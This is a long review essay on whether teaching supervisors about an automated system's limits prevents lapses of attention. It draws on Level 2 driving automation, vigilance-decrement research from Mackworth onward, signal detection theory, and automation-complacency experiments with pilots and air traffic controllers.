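# Whether knowing an automated system's limits prevents lapses of attention while supervising it

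## Supervising an automated system: the task, and what can be known about it

Many automated systems do most of a job and leave a person to watch them. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, clinicians check the advice of diagnostic software, and drivers sit at the wheel of cars that steer themselves on motorways. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes, divided the operator's remaining work into monitoring the system and taking over from it. Both depend on the person noticing that something has gone wrong.

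The usual precaution is to tell the supervisor that the system can fail. Legislators have taken up the same idea in the EU's AI Act, which uses the term "AI literacy" for the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Researchers disagree about whether knowing that a system can fail keeps a person watching it. Cars are a good place to begin because the supervisor's duties there have a written definition.

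### What a Level 2 driver has to do

SAE International's engineering standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). It defines Level 2, or partial driving automation, as a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible throughout. Most driving automation on sale is Level 2, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026).

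The driver's share of the task at level 2 is larger than it feels. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarises the role in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." The entry *level 2 driving automation*, from an international vocabulary of transport terms, leaves the driver to complete "the object and event detection and response", which means spotting the stopped lorry or the missing lane line and doing something about it. The SAE table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, also requires the driver to decide when to switch the system on and to resume the whole task immediately when necessary, which is called the takeover.

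At Level 3, the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 2, the driver cannot count on such a request. The system may sound an alert, or it may keep steering toward a barrier without one, and *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cautions against assuming that an alert will come early enough for a takeover. According to *Part A Addendum*, a research filing by NHTSA, the regulator demands constant watching because nobody has consistently defined, or knows in advance, all the circumstances that require the driver to step in. A driver therefore cannot learn a complete list of the system's limits.

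Supervisors also have little time to react. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a newsletter article, roughly estimates that a drive can turn from uneventful to fatal within several seconds, while a supervisor who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to regain awareness of the road. People who do this work describe it as different from driving. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, one participant said that checking the car for mistakes while also following the traffic amounted to "almost 2 sets of drivers."

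### Two accounts of why supervision fails

One account attributes lapses to the supervisor's attention and physiology, so teaching people about a system's limits would not address the cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made this claim early, in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020). It said the problem persists even among drivers who understand the limits and have resolved to stay focused. As automation becomes more reliable, it said, drivers blink longer and more often, their minds wander, and the light workload tempts them to text or check email. These effects include both bodily changes, such as longer blinks, and things drivers decide to do, such as checking email.

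*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the physiological argument. Sharpe and Tyndall write that attention pulses several times a second, that the brain's chemical systems for intense focus cannot run without recovery, and that microsleeps become more frequent with time on task even during normal wakefulness. Because these constraints apply to everyone, they argue that neither training nor willpower can produce perfect vigilance and that designers should stop building systems that require it. In *Designing for human attention*, they attribute the problem to biological boundaries, "not training deficits".

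A driver does not need perfect vigilance, though. A dip in attention that lasts a fraction of a second does no harm if the stopped car is still six seconds ahead. The argument shows that training cannot eliminate lapses, but not how far training, or a good reason to care, can shorten them or move them to safer moments. Sharpe and Tyndall themselves report two findings that suggest some room for improvement. After intensive training, elite soldiers sustained high performance beyond the usual limits. And in a 2015 experiment, participants whose performance had declined returned to their early accuracy once the experimenters told them that the time left on the task depended on how well they did. That information restored their attention, although it concerned their own payoff and not the weak points of any system.

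The opposing account starts with drivers misunderstanding the system. Drivers need to know accurately what the automation can do and what they themselves must do from moment to moment. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) cites research in which drivers often lacked this understanding, which can lead to misuse and overreliance. On this view, a driver who believes the car will brake for anything in its path has no reason to watch for stationary vehicles, and teaching gives them that reason and shows them where to look. IIHS accepts that drivers misunderstand these systems, citing its own survey in which many consumers seemed to think Level 2 cars were practically self-driving.

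Both accounts can be true of different drivers, or of the same driver on different days. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* takes roughly that position, arguing that education could do much to raise awareness of limits but may still be insufficient. Breaking the disagreement into steps makes it easier to test.

### From knowing a limit to acting on it

For knowledge of a limit to prevent a crash, the supervisor has to:

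1. know the limit;
2. recall it at the right moment;
3. keep looking;
4. notice the failure;
5. act in time.

Suppose a driver has read that their car may not brake for a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the car ahead changes lanes. Months later, the car ahead moves over. Having read this helps only if the driver is watching the road, remembers the limit at that moment, notices that their own car is not slowing, and brakes in time.

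Teaching directly affects only the first step, knowing the limit, and failures at the later steps add up. In an invented example, if a driver who knows the limit completes each of the other four steps 90% of the time, they will complete all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Better teaching cannot raise that figure unless it also improves a later step. Knowledge isn't always necessary, because a driver who has never heard of the limit may still brake if they happen to be looking. The fair measure of a lesson is therefore how much more often taught drivers act in time than untaught ones, and a quiz score measures only the first step.

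Knowledge of a system's limits means what a supervisor has been told or has learned about where, when and how often the system fails. It includes both general warnings and knowledge of particular conditions. A general warning that the system can fail and needs watching applies equally at every moment of a trip, so it doesn't help the supervisor pick out the riskier ones. Knowledge of particular conditions is more useful for recall because it ties the danger to something visible, such as the hills and curves where, according to IIHS, all these systems can fail to follow the road. Its weakness is that the list of conditions may be incomplete.

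Supervisors can also learn a system's limits by experiencing its errors, in training or in use, and perhaps having to brake. A driver who accepts a manual's statement of those limits may still expect the car to stop, and an unpleasant surprise may change that expectation when the manual did not. Experiments can test whether it does, and for how long.

The remaining kind of knowledge is about the supervisor's own attention, including how it fades on a dull road and how slowly it returns. Supervisors who have this knowledge do not necessarily use it. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports that 76% of surveyed users said they switched the system off when they did not trust it, but only 26% said they did so when bored and 22% when they noticed themselves becoming sleepy. These are questionnaire answers,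 not observed behaviour, but the question was about sleepiness that drivers had already noticed, so a failure to notice it does not explain the low figure. Some drivers may well leave the system on because they are tired.

### Four ways supervision fails

A lapse of attention is a period in which the supervisor is not taking in what is needed to notice a failure, whether because of looking away, mind wandering or sleepiness. A supervisor may become sleepy or involuntarily less attentive, choose to do something else, or look without taking in what is there. Supervision can also fail without a lapse, when the supervisor is paying attention but reacts too late. Only sleepiness and involuntary decline are plainly physiological. A choice to do something else responds to reasons and penalties, and the other two failures depend heavily on what the person expects and what else the person is doing.

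Researchers measure involuntary decline through the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals over time on watch. Signal detection theory separates two ways detection can fall. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, may drop, or the response criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before responding, may rise. A tired watcher may no longer see the difference between a fault and normal running, or may see it as well as ever but wait longer before reporting a fault. Both lead to more misses, so a simple count of misses cannot distinguish them.

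A tired or bored supervisor can miss signals for reasons other than a decline in attention over time. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, put sixteen Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator and asked them to make the routine altitude callouts of the monitoring pilot. The pilots knew exactly what to watch for, but they missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and their performance did not fall as each watch went on. They made 82% of the callouts when they were doing nothing else and 42% when they were talking or handling equipment. Casner and Schooler attributed 23 of the misses to such interruptions, wandering thoughts or both, and none to depletion over time. The other 12 were unexplained. Each watch lasted only about sixteen minutes, so the study cannot rule out decline over longer ones.

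Mind wandering seems to be only partly voluntary. The pilots reported off-task thoughts at 31% of the probes that came while a callout was pending and 43% of those during a break from callouts, which suggests they had some control over when their minds wandered. A UC Santa Barbara news item, *Mission Impossible?*, concluded that people are unlikely to get better at this work whatever the selection or training. But the paper raises the possibility that pilots could learn to confine mind wandering to safer moments.

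A choice to do something else is easier to recognise than a lapse of attention. Interviewees in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* described working on a laptop and, in one instance, covering 44 miles without looking up. The Tesla driver who died at Mountain View, California, in 2018 was playing a game on his phone. The paper reports this pattern with Autopilot, Tesla's standard driver assistance, but not with the test version of FSD. Human physiology is the same with both systems, so the difference must come from something about the system or the driver's view of it.

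The literature has two terms for relying too heavily on an automated system. Automation complacency is poorer detection of malfunctions when a task is automated than when the same person does it by hand. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* requires that a person is monitoring an automated system, that their monitoring falls below some proper rate, and that a performance failure results. Automation bias is the use of an aid's output in place of one's own checking, so that its omissions and wrong advice go unnoticed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it as clinicians accepting the system's guidance and no longer searching for evidence. Neither term identifies a cause. The NTSB, which investigates crashes in the US, makes this explicit in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, where it says complacency can lead either to unintentional mind wandering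 or to intentional misuse.

Looking at something without taking it in is harder to detect from outside. A driver's eyes can rest on a brake light while talk or worry uses up the capacity needed to register it. To study this, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, recorded where people looked in a simulator and then gave them an unannounced recognition test on the roadside billboards. A production car cannot give such a test. Its driver monitoring, the equipment that estimates from the steering wheel or a camera whether the driver is attending and issues reminders, works from hands, head and gaze. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* lists improvements that investigators now want. They include warnings about accumulated short glances away and a way to tell a real look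 at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, both of which concern where the eyes point.

A driver can be looking in the right place and still react too late. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system before an obstacle appeared. Of the 76 drivers in the reported results, 21 (28%) crashed into a car or a bag while looking at it, despite explicit instruction on the system's limits and their duty to supervise. This counts against such instruction, though the researchers' explanation is that the drivers did not understand that they had to act, which is a mistake about the system that teaching is supposed to correct. The 28% alone also doesn't show how many drivers would have crashed without instruction.

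## How detection declines over time on watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and strongly motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on monitoring by tank crews and similar teams. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate the problem, and his experiments, published in 1948, began the laboratory study of vigilance.

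### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's test used a plain white dial with a 6-inch pointer that jumped the same distance every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 jumps. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

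*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly, and recovered fully after a break. Other laboratories found declines of similar shape but different size. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two it fell from roughly 70% to just above 50%.

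Most of the loss in detection comes early in a watch. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to eye fatigue. He later estimated that at least half the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. By that estimate, Casner and Schooler's sixteen-minute watches were long enough for their pilots to show some decline, but they showed none. However, a cockpit is busier than a clock face, and Teichner noted that complex displays tend to produce less decline. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

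Two of Mackworth's other conditions bear more directly on whether a warning helps. In one, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. After an hour, the message came and encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned participants to be on high alert during that period and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect.

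Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's aims does not reduce the decline. The support for this is weak because it comes from a single condition, in which the danger was fictional and participants had an extra display to watch. The telephone result is also ambiguous, since the ringing alone would make most people more alert, whatever the caller said. Shalev attributes the benefit to the encouragement, while *The vigilance decrement* attributes it to the interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

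### What changes when a watcher starts to miss

Signal detection theory tells lost sensitivity apart from a stricter criterion by counting false alarms (reports of a signal when there was none) as well as hits. It treats every event as producing some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. The evidence varies from event to event, but it is higher on average for signals, and the observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

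d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means that the observer wants more evidence before reporting.

In an invented example, a watcher's hit rate falls from 80% to 60% over the watch, and the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. Sensitivity (d′) drops from 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5 to 0.25 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.3, while the response criterion (c) rises from about 0.4 to about 0.9. The table adds three more hypothetical cases.

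| Invented watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| End of the watch | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Only the criterion changes | 63% | 1.6% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 77% | 6% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Nothing changes, but the watcher is absent a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The change in criterion alone would have accounted for about 17 of the 20 points this watcher lost. The criterion depends on what people expect and how serious they think a miss would be, and an instructor can tell them about both. Sensitivity depends on how distinct the signal is and how well the observer takes it in. Practice may improve sensitivity, but a warning probably won't.

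Being better informed does not always mean catching more signals. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, sets out the formula for the best threshold:

β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here β is how many times likelier the evidence must be under a signal than under noise before the observer should report a signal. Suppose that one event in 100 is a signal, as on Mackworth's clock, that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and that correct answers have no separate value. The best β is then 1, and an observer with a d′ of 2.5 catches 89% of signals. If an instructor truthfully says that only one event in 1,000 is a signal, the best β rises to about 10, and the same observer, using that β, catches 63%. Convincing the observer that a miss is ten times as bad as before brings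 β back to about 1. So telling observers that a system seldom fails raises their threshold, while telling them that its failures can kill lowers it, and many safety briefings do both.

All of this assumes that the observer takes in every event. The last row of the table shows a watcher whose eyesight and standards are the same as at the start, but who is asleep, looking away or thinking about something else for a quarter of the time, and reports nothing during those lapses. A researcher working only from the hits and false alarms would infer lower sensitivity and greater caution. Jerison and Pickett pointed to inattention as a third possibility in 1963, when they emphasised the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display. It may be the most important of the three for a driver, and telling an inattentive watcher that misses are serious helps only if it makes the lapses shorter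 or rarer.

### When sensitivity itself falls

Researchers have disagreed about whether sensitivity falls during a watch since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a change in the criterion, while J. F. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 Swets reported that the criterion had grown stricter in many studies and that this often accounted for the whole decline in detection. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

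Parasuraman (1979) found that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his tasks, people heard a tone up to 30 times a minute and listened for one slightly louder than the usual tone, which they had to remember. When the signal was a tone inside a burst of noise, which could be detected without remembering earlier sounds, sensitivity did not fall even at the fast rate.

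See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. They calculated an effect size for each condition by dividing the drop in sensitivity from the first period to the last by a measure of the variability in the data. *The vigilance decrement* reports that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with a mean effect size of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity were much more common than earlier reviewers had believed.

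The size of the drop still depended on the task. For sensory signals that observers had to compare with memory, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For symbols such as digits, when everything needed was displayed at once, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. A faster rate slightly reduced the effect for sensory signals that didn't require memory and for symbols that did. A driver needs memory to notice that a car is sitting a little closer to the lane line than usual, but can recognise a stopped lorry on sight. Going by See and colleagues' results, time on watch may therefore reduce a supervisor's ability to spot subtle misbehaviour more than the ability to recognise an obvious obstacle, although neither is much like a laboratory stimulus that repeats every few seconds.

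Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many of the apparent losses of sensitivity over a watch were an artefact. Most vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. If people then raise their criterion for responding, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall any further, so calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals, and showed one group some deceptive words for animals without four legs. The deceptive words produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only the targets with these words, the criterion still rose but sensitivity did not fall.

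Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed the theory and methods behind this argument, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a different method, fitting curves that relate detection to signal strength. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses in which people failed to respond at all. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a large existing dataset and found that lapses better explained the apparent fall in sensitivity. The newest study is a conference poster on one continuous task by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), titled *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

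The best-supported part of the decline is a rising criterion, meaning that observers need stronger evidence before they report a signal. The loss of sensitivity varies with the task and the method of analysis. Lapses went largely unmeasured for decades because the standard formulas do not account for them.

### Why attention declines

Psychologists have offered many explanations, and four of them give different answers on whether knowledge could help.

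According to the depletion account, sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource that only rest restores. Its supporters point out that watching for rare signals is hard work. Grier (2003) cites high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on perceived workload, among people doing vigilance tasks. Detection also tends to decline faster when the task is harder. If depletion is the cause, even a supervisor who knows everything about the system will detect less as the watch goes on, and the remedy is a shorter watch.

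An older view is that attention declines because a dull task demands too little and leaves the watcher under-aroused. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes two later versions of this view. In the "mindlessness" theory, the watcher processes everything less, while in the mind-wandering theory, attention moves from the task to unrelated thoughts. Either version suggests making the job more engaging, which is awkward when the automation was meant to reduce work.

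According to the opportunity-cost account, detection declines because people's priorities shift, while their capacity for attention stays the same. Watching a dial keeps them from thinking about dinner or tomorrow's meeting, and the longer nothing happens, the less worthwhile watching seems. This explanation is the most favourable to teaching people a system's limits, because a person who learns where the system fails has a better reason to pay attention there.

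In the resource-control account of Thomson and colleagues (2015), total capacity also stays constant, but the control that keeps attention on the task weakens with time, so mind wandering takes up a growing share of that capacity. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together, as this account requires, though this does not show which causes which. A person whose control is weakening may know why they should be watching and still drift away.

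Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, test the depletion account against the others, which they group as "resource sharing". If a resource is running out, an incentive might persuade people to use more of it and do better overall, but their performance should still fall at the usual rate. If people are dividing up a constant resource, a good enough reason could keep their performance level without any rest.

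In one experiment, 595 students did a nine-minute task in five blocks. A character flashed up for 40 milliseconds about once a second, and the students pressed a key when it was a zero and did nothing when it was a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause between blocks, during which 302 of the students also saw their score for the last block, calculated as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Detection sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without the score and by 0.03 with it, and the students who saw their scores also performed better overall. Both groups had the same pauses, so rest cannot explain the difference.

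This result is a problem for a simple depletion theory, at least over nine minutes. It does not show that people could maintain their performance through a two-hour drive, when depletion may matter more. It also does not distinguish between the three remaining accounts, because a score could relieve boredom, make the task more worthwhile or remind people of the task when their minds wander. The 2015 experiment that Sharpe and Tyndall describe, in which a new payoff restored people's accuracy, fits the opportunity-cost account more closely.

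*The vigilance decrement* sides with Broadbent, who thought that no single theory would cover all the findings.

### Signal rates, feedback, pay and breaks

If part of the decline is a rising criterion, the criterion may rise because people learn how rare signals are. Craig (1978) argued that watchers first overestimate the signal rate, then report fewer signals until their reports match the rate they observe. He found strong support for this in 30 published studies. Training can cause the overestimate, because instructors pack many signals into a short session. In a related proposal, which Gawron calls the vicious circle hypothesis, watchers judge how common signals are from their own reports. Each miss makes signals seem rarer, which raises the criterion and leads to more misses.

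Telling people the true signal rate, or training them at a realistic one, should therefore reduce the decline, and Gawron lists both among the measures that work. But a smaller decline doesn't necessarily mean better detection. In several studies that *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites, people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, whatever the rate in the test. The findings are compatible if people who expect few signals begin the watch with a strict criterion for reporting one, so that their detection rate starts lower and has less room to fall. A driver who overestimates how often the car fails might be safer than one who knows the true rate, but ordinary use would soon correct the overestimate.

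Feedback on results has a better record. Robison and colleagues list a dozen or so studies in which it improved detection and four in which it did not. In several, the decline shrank or disappeared. Two findings count against the idea that feedback works by teaching people about the task. False feedback, unrelated to the person's performance, also helped in some experiments. In a study by Teo and colleagues, soldiers trained with feedback to detect improvised bombs outperformed a group trained without it on a later test that gave no feedback. The training had raised their starting level, but their detection still declined during the test.

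Feedback is also hard to supply outside a laboratory, because someone has to know which signals the watcher missed. If a driver looks away for ten seconds and nothing happens, the only feedback is that looking away caused no harm.

*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* and other papers report that the prospect of a reward can also reduce the decline. Drivers already have a great deal at stake, as the radar operators did, but they are unlikely to be penalized for any one lapse, while participants in an experiment can expect to be paid.

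Breaks are the most dependable remedy. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and speed. The ten-second pauses in Robison and colleagues' control group were evidently not enough. Drivers can take such breaks from supervising by taking over the steering, if they recognise when they need one.

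Fisk and Schneider (1981) had people practise a detection task over several hundred trials until recognition became automatic, meaning fast and nearly effortless. Performance then stayed stable throughout the watch, and declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate attention. On this basis, *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that proper training might help people cope with demanding watches. A driver would need to encounter the same recognisable failure hundreds of times to detect it automatically. Ordinary driving does not offer that much practice, but a simulator might.

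### Drowsiness and other bodily signs

Some of the decline is plainly biological and not the result of poor briefing, since rats and jumping spiders show it too. Melrose and colleagues (2019) compared jumping spiders with people over three periods of about four minutes. The spiders' detection rate fell from about 57% to 40%, and the people's from about 80% to 70%. In a follow-up experiment, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline.

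Gawron notes that people's detection is poorer when their recorded physiological arousal is lower, and that caffeine, nicotine, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock all reduce the decline over time. Arousal does not fully explain the decline, because detection declines more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the new operators seem more motivated and alert.

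Sleep loss has a clearer effect. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a person presses a key as soon as a timer appears, and researchers usually count a response slower than half a second as a lapse. *The vigilance decrement* reports that even a three-minute version detects the effects of losing about four hours' sleep. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that sleep deprivation also appears to steepen the decline over time. Knowing where a car's lane-keeping fails does not help a tired driver stay alert. Knowing about tiredness might help if it led the driver to stop, but the survey of partial-automation users suggests that many would not act on it.

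Researchers also record electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Alpha activity tends to rise when a person relaxes or disengages, and theta activity tends to rise with mental workload, according to *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving*. These measures let researchers look for disengagement in a moving car without staging a failure, but they are indirect, since a relaxed driver may still brake in time.

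### Drivers under partial automation

Level 2 driving seems likely to produce this decline because it leaves a person on a monotonous road with little to do, a state that McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, call cognitive underload.

Simulator studies mostly support the concern. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), most drivers responded early to developing hazards when driving by hand, but tended to wait and react when supervising the car with their hands off the wheel. This is a difference between two ways of driving, not a decline over time, and drivers may have waited because they were unsure whether the car would deal with the hazard itself. The researchers caution that behaviour in a simulator may not match behaviour on the road.

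*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured the brain's responses to individual events and reports less attention even in short drives, too soon for a long watch to be the cause. *Mind the road*, a 2025 EEG study, found more alpha activity under partial automation than in manual driving, which is consistent with drivers being less engaged. But theta and beta activity were also higher, and higher theta usually goes with more mental work, so the recordings do not simply show drivers disengaging.

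Results from real roads look different at first. A University of Utah group had 71 people, 39 younger and 32 middle-aged, drive four production cars on interstate highways, both by hand and with partial automation. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reported no difference between the two modes in heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, or responses to a small secondary task that measures drivers' spare capacity. *This is your brain on autopilot* (McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) reported little difference in frontal theta and parietal alpha brain activity.

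These papers are less independent than they look and are probably best treated as one large study with several outcomes. The research teams overlap, each of the two age groups has the same number of people in both papers, and the technical report *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) describes the same kinds of measurement. People driving an unfamiliar car while researchers record their heart and brain activity also have reasons to stay alert that may fade over weeks of ownership.

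*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises an experiment that measured the vigilance decrement in a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, the same four makes that McDonnell and colleagues used. The decrement was larger in Level 2 than in manual driving. This need not contradict the finding of no difference. A driver who starts an automated stretch slightly more alert than usual and finishes it slightly less alert can have the same average as a driver whose alertness stays constant, so the average doesn't show the drop in alertness late in the drive, when a failure would be most dangerous.

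The size of the decline also varied significantly from car to car, which the summary attributes to the design of each system. Part of the decline on the road must therefore depend on system design, which manufacturers can change, even when the driver's knowledge and physiology stay the same.

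## Why people watch a reliable system less, even when told it can fail

In most vigilance experiments, people had one task and no help with it. People who supervise automation often have other tasks, and they have usually seen the system work correctly many times before it fails. In experiments that combine these two conditions, people miss failures that they easily catch when monitoring is their only task.

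### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on target by hand, managed its fuel and supervised an automated routine that dealt with system malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to catch it.

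The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it dealt with, stayed at the same high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants detected 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the monitoring to do, they detected nearly all the failures, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

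Average reliability does not explain the gap. The varying routine alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%, so it averaged about 72%, which is between the two constant levels. A more reliable routine can also let more malfunctions through overall if its user watches it poorly. Suppose the 33% figure applies to the more reliable constant routine. That routine handles 87.5% of malfunctions and its user catches a third of the rest, so about 8% get past both. The varying routine handles only about 72%, but its user catches 82% of the rest, so about 5% get past both.

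Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the experiment with 24 people and recorded their eye movements. Their analysis is a chapter in IFIP's 2004 conference volume *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*. The simulation produced 16 engine malfunctions every ten minutes. The highly reliable routine corrected 14 of them and the less reliable one corrected nine, leaving the rest to the participant. Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that the routine would sometimes fail. Even so, the participants whose routine stayed highly reliable had the lowest detection rate of any group, and they looked at the gauges significantly less than people whose routine had constantly low or varying reliability.

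A general warning was therefore not enough to keep people looking. The experiment cannot show whether the warning had any effect, because everyone received it. The warning also did not help participants choose when to look, since failures came at random and nothing on the screen hinted that one was coming. In another 2004 paper, Bagheri and Jamieson reported that the problem was more likely when people received no explanation of the automation's behaviour. This is modest evidence that teaching people how the automation behaves helps, provided the teaching goes beyond "this can fail".

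The two experiments differ on whether constant reliability itself causes poor detection. Parasuraman and colleagues found poor detection with constant reliability in general, but in the replication, people with a consistently unreliable routine did much better than those with a consistently reliable one. High reliability may therefore impair detection more than constant reliability does.

The design also hid people's mistakes from them. If a participant did not respond to a failure within ten seconds, the gauge reset itself and the computer recorded a miss without telling the participant. Someone who looked back a moment later would have seen a normal reading, just as if the routine had corrected the fault, so each miss made the routine look more reliable than it was.

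### A single failure

Two to seven failures in ten minutes is far more than people would tolerate in a product. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this objection by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Some participants supervised it while doing other tasks, some monitored the same complex display with no other tasks, and some did a simple vigilance task.

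People who had several tasks were more likely to detect the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. The same was true of people doing the simple vigilance task. People who only monitored the complex display detected the failure equally well early and late. A single failure is therefore enough to reveal the problem, and its timing still matters. People with several tasks may look less as they see the system continue to work reliably, while people with a very dull task may lose attention.

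De Waard and colleagues (1999) staged a comparable failure for drivers, in which another car pushed in front of an automated car that did not react. Half the drivers did not notice the other car. We can't tell from that figure alone how many would have noticed it while driving by hand, but it is some evidence that the laboratory result is not limited to engine gauges.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

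The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that pilots did better than non-pilots on this kind of simulation but still watched a reliable system less closely. The effect is therefore not limited to volunteers who have never flown, who may watch a simulated engine badly because they do not know what its failure would mean. Even an hour of practice on the task did not remove the effect.

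The result on practice weakens the case for teaching less than it seems to. Practice with a routine that mostly works gives people more evidence that it works, but it doesn't teach them where the routine fails or how long they have to respond.

Researchers have also tested experienced air traffic controllers with a conflict probe, software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close to each other. A reliable probe helped them, but when it failed to flag a conflict, they were worse at finding it than when they worked without a probe. Finding conflicts is a central part of their job, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the result.

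Some professionals keep using a system while it is failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes experiments by Riley in which people sorted letters from numbers and corrected a drifting marker, and could hand the sorting to an automated aid. Among students, the proportion using the aid did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the failure. Riley measured whether people used the aid, not how well they monitored it. The decision to use an aid comes after the decision to check it, so a pilot may notice that an aid is unreliable and still keep it on because there is too much else to do.

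Competing work also appears to reduce monitoring in actual flights. Jones and Endsley (1996) analysed 143 incidents that crews and others had reported to a US aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error in the crews' awareness of their situation, and its most common cause was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category, though people reporting their own mistakes may find it easier to admit to being busy than to having trusted a machine too much.

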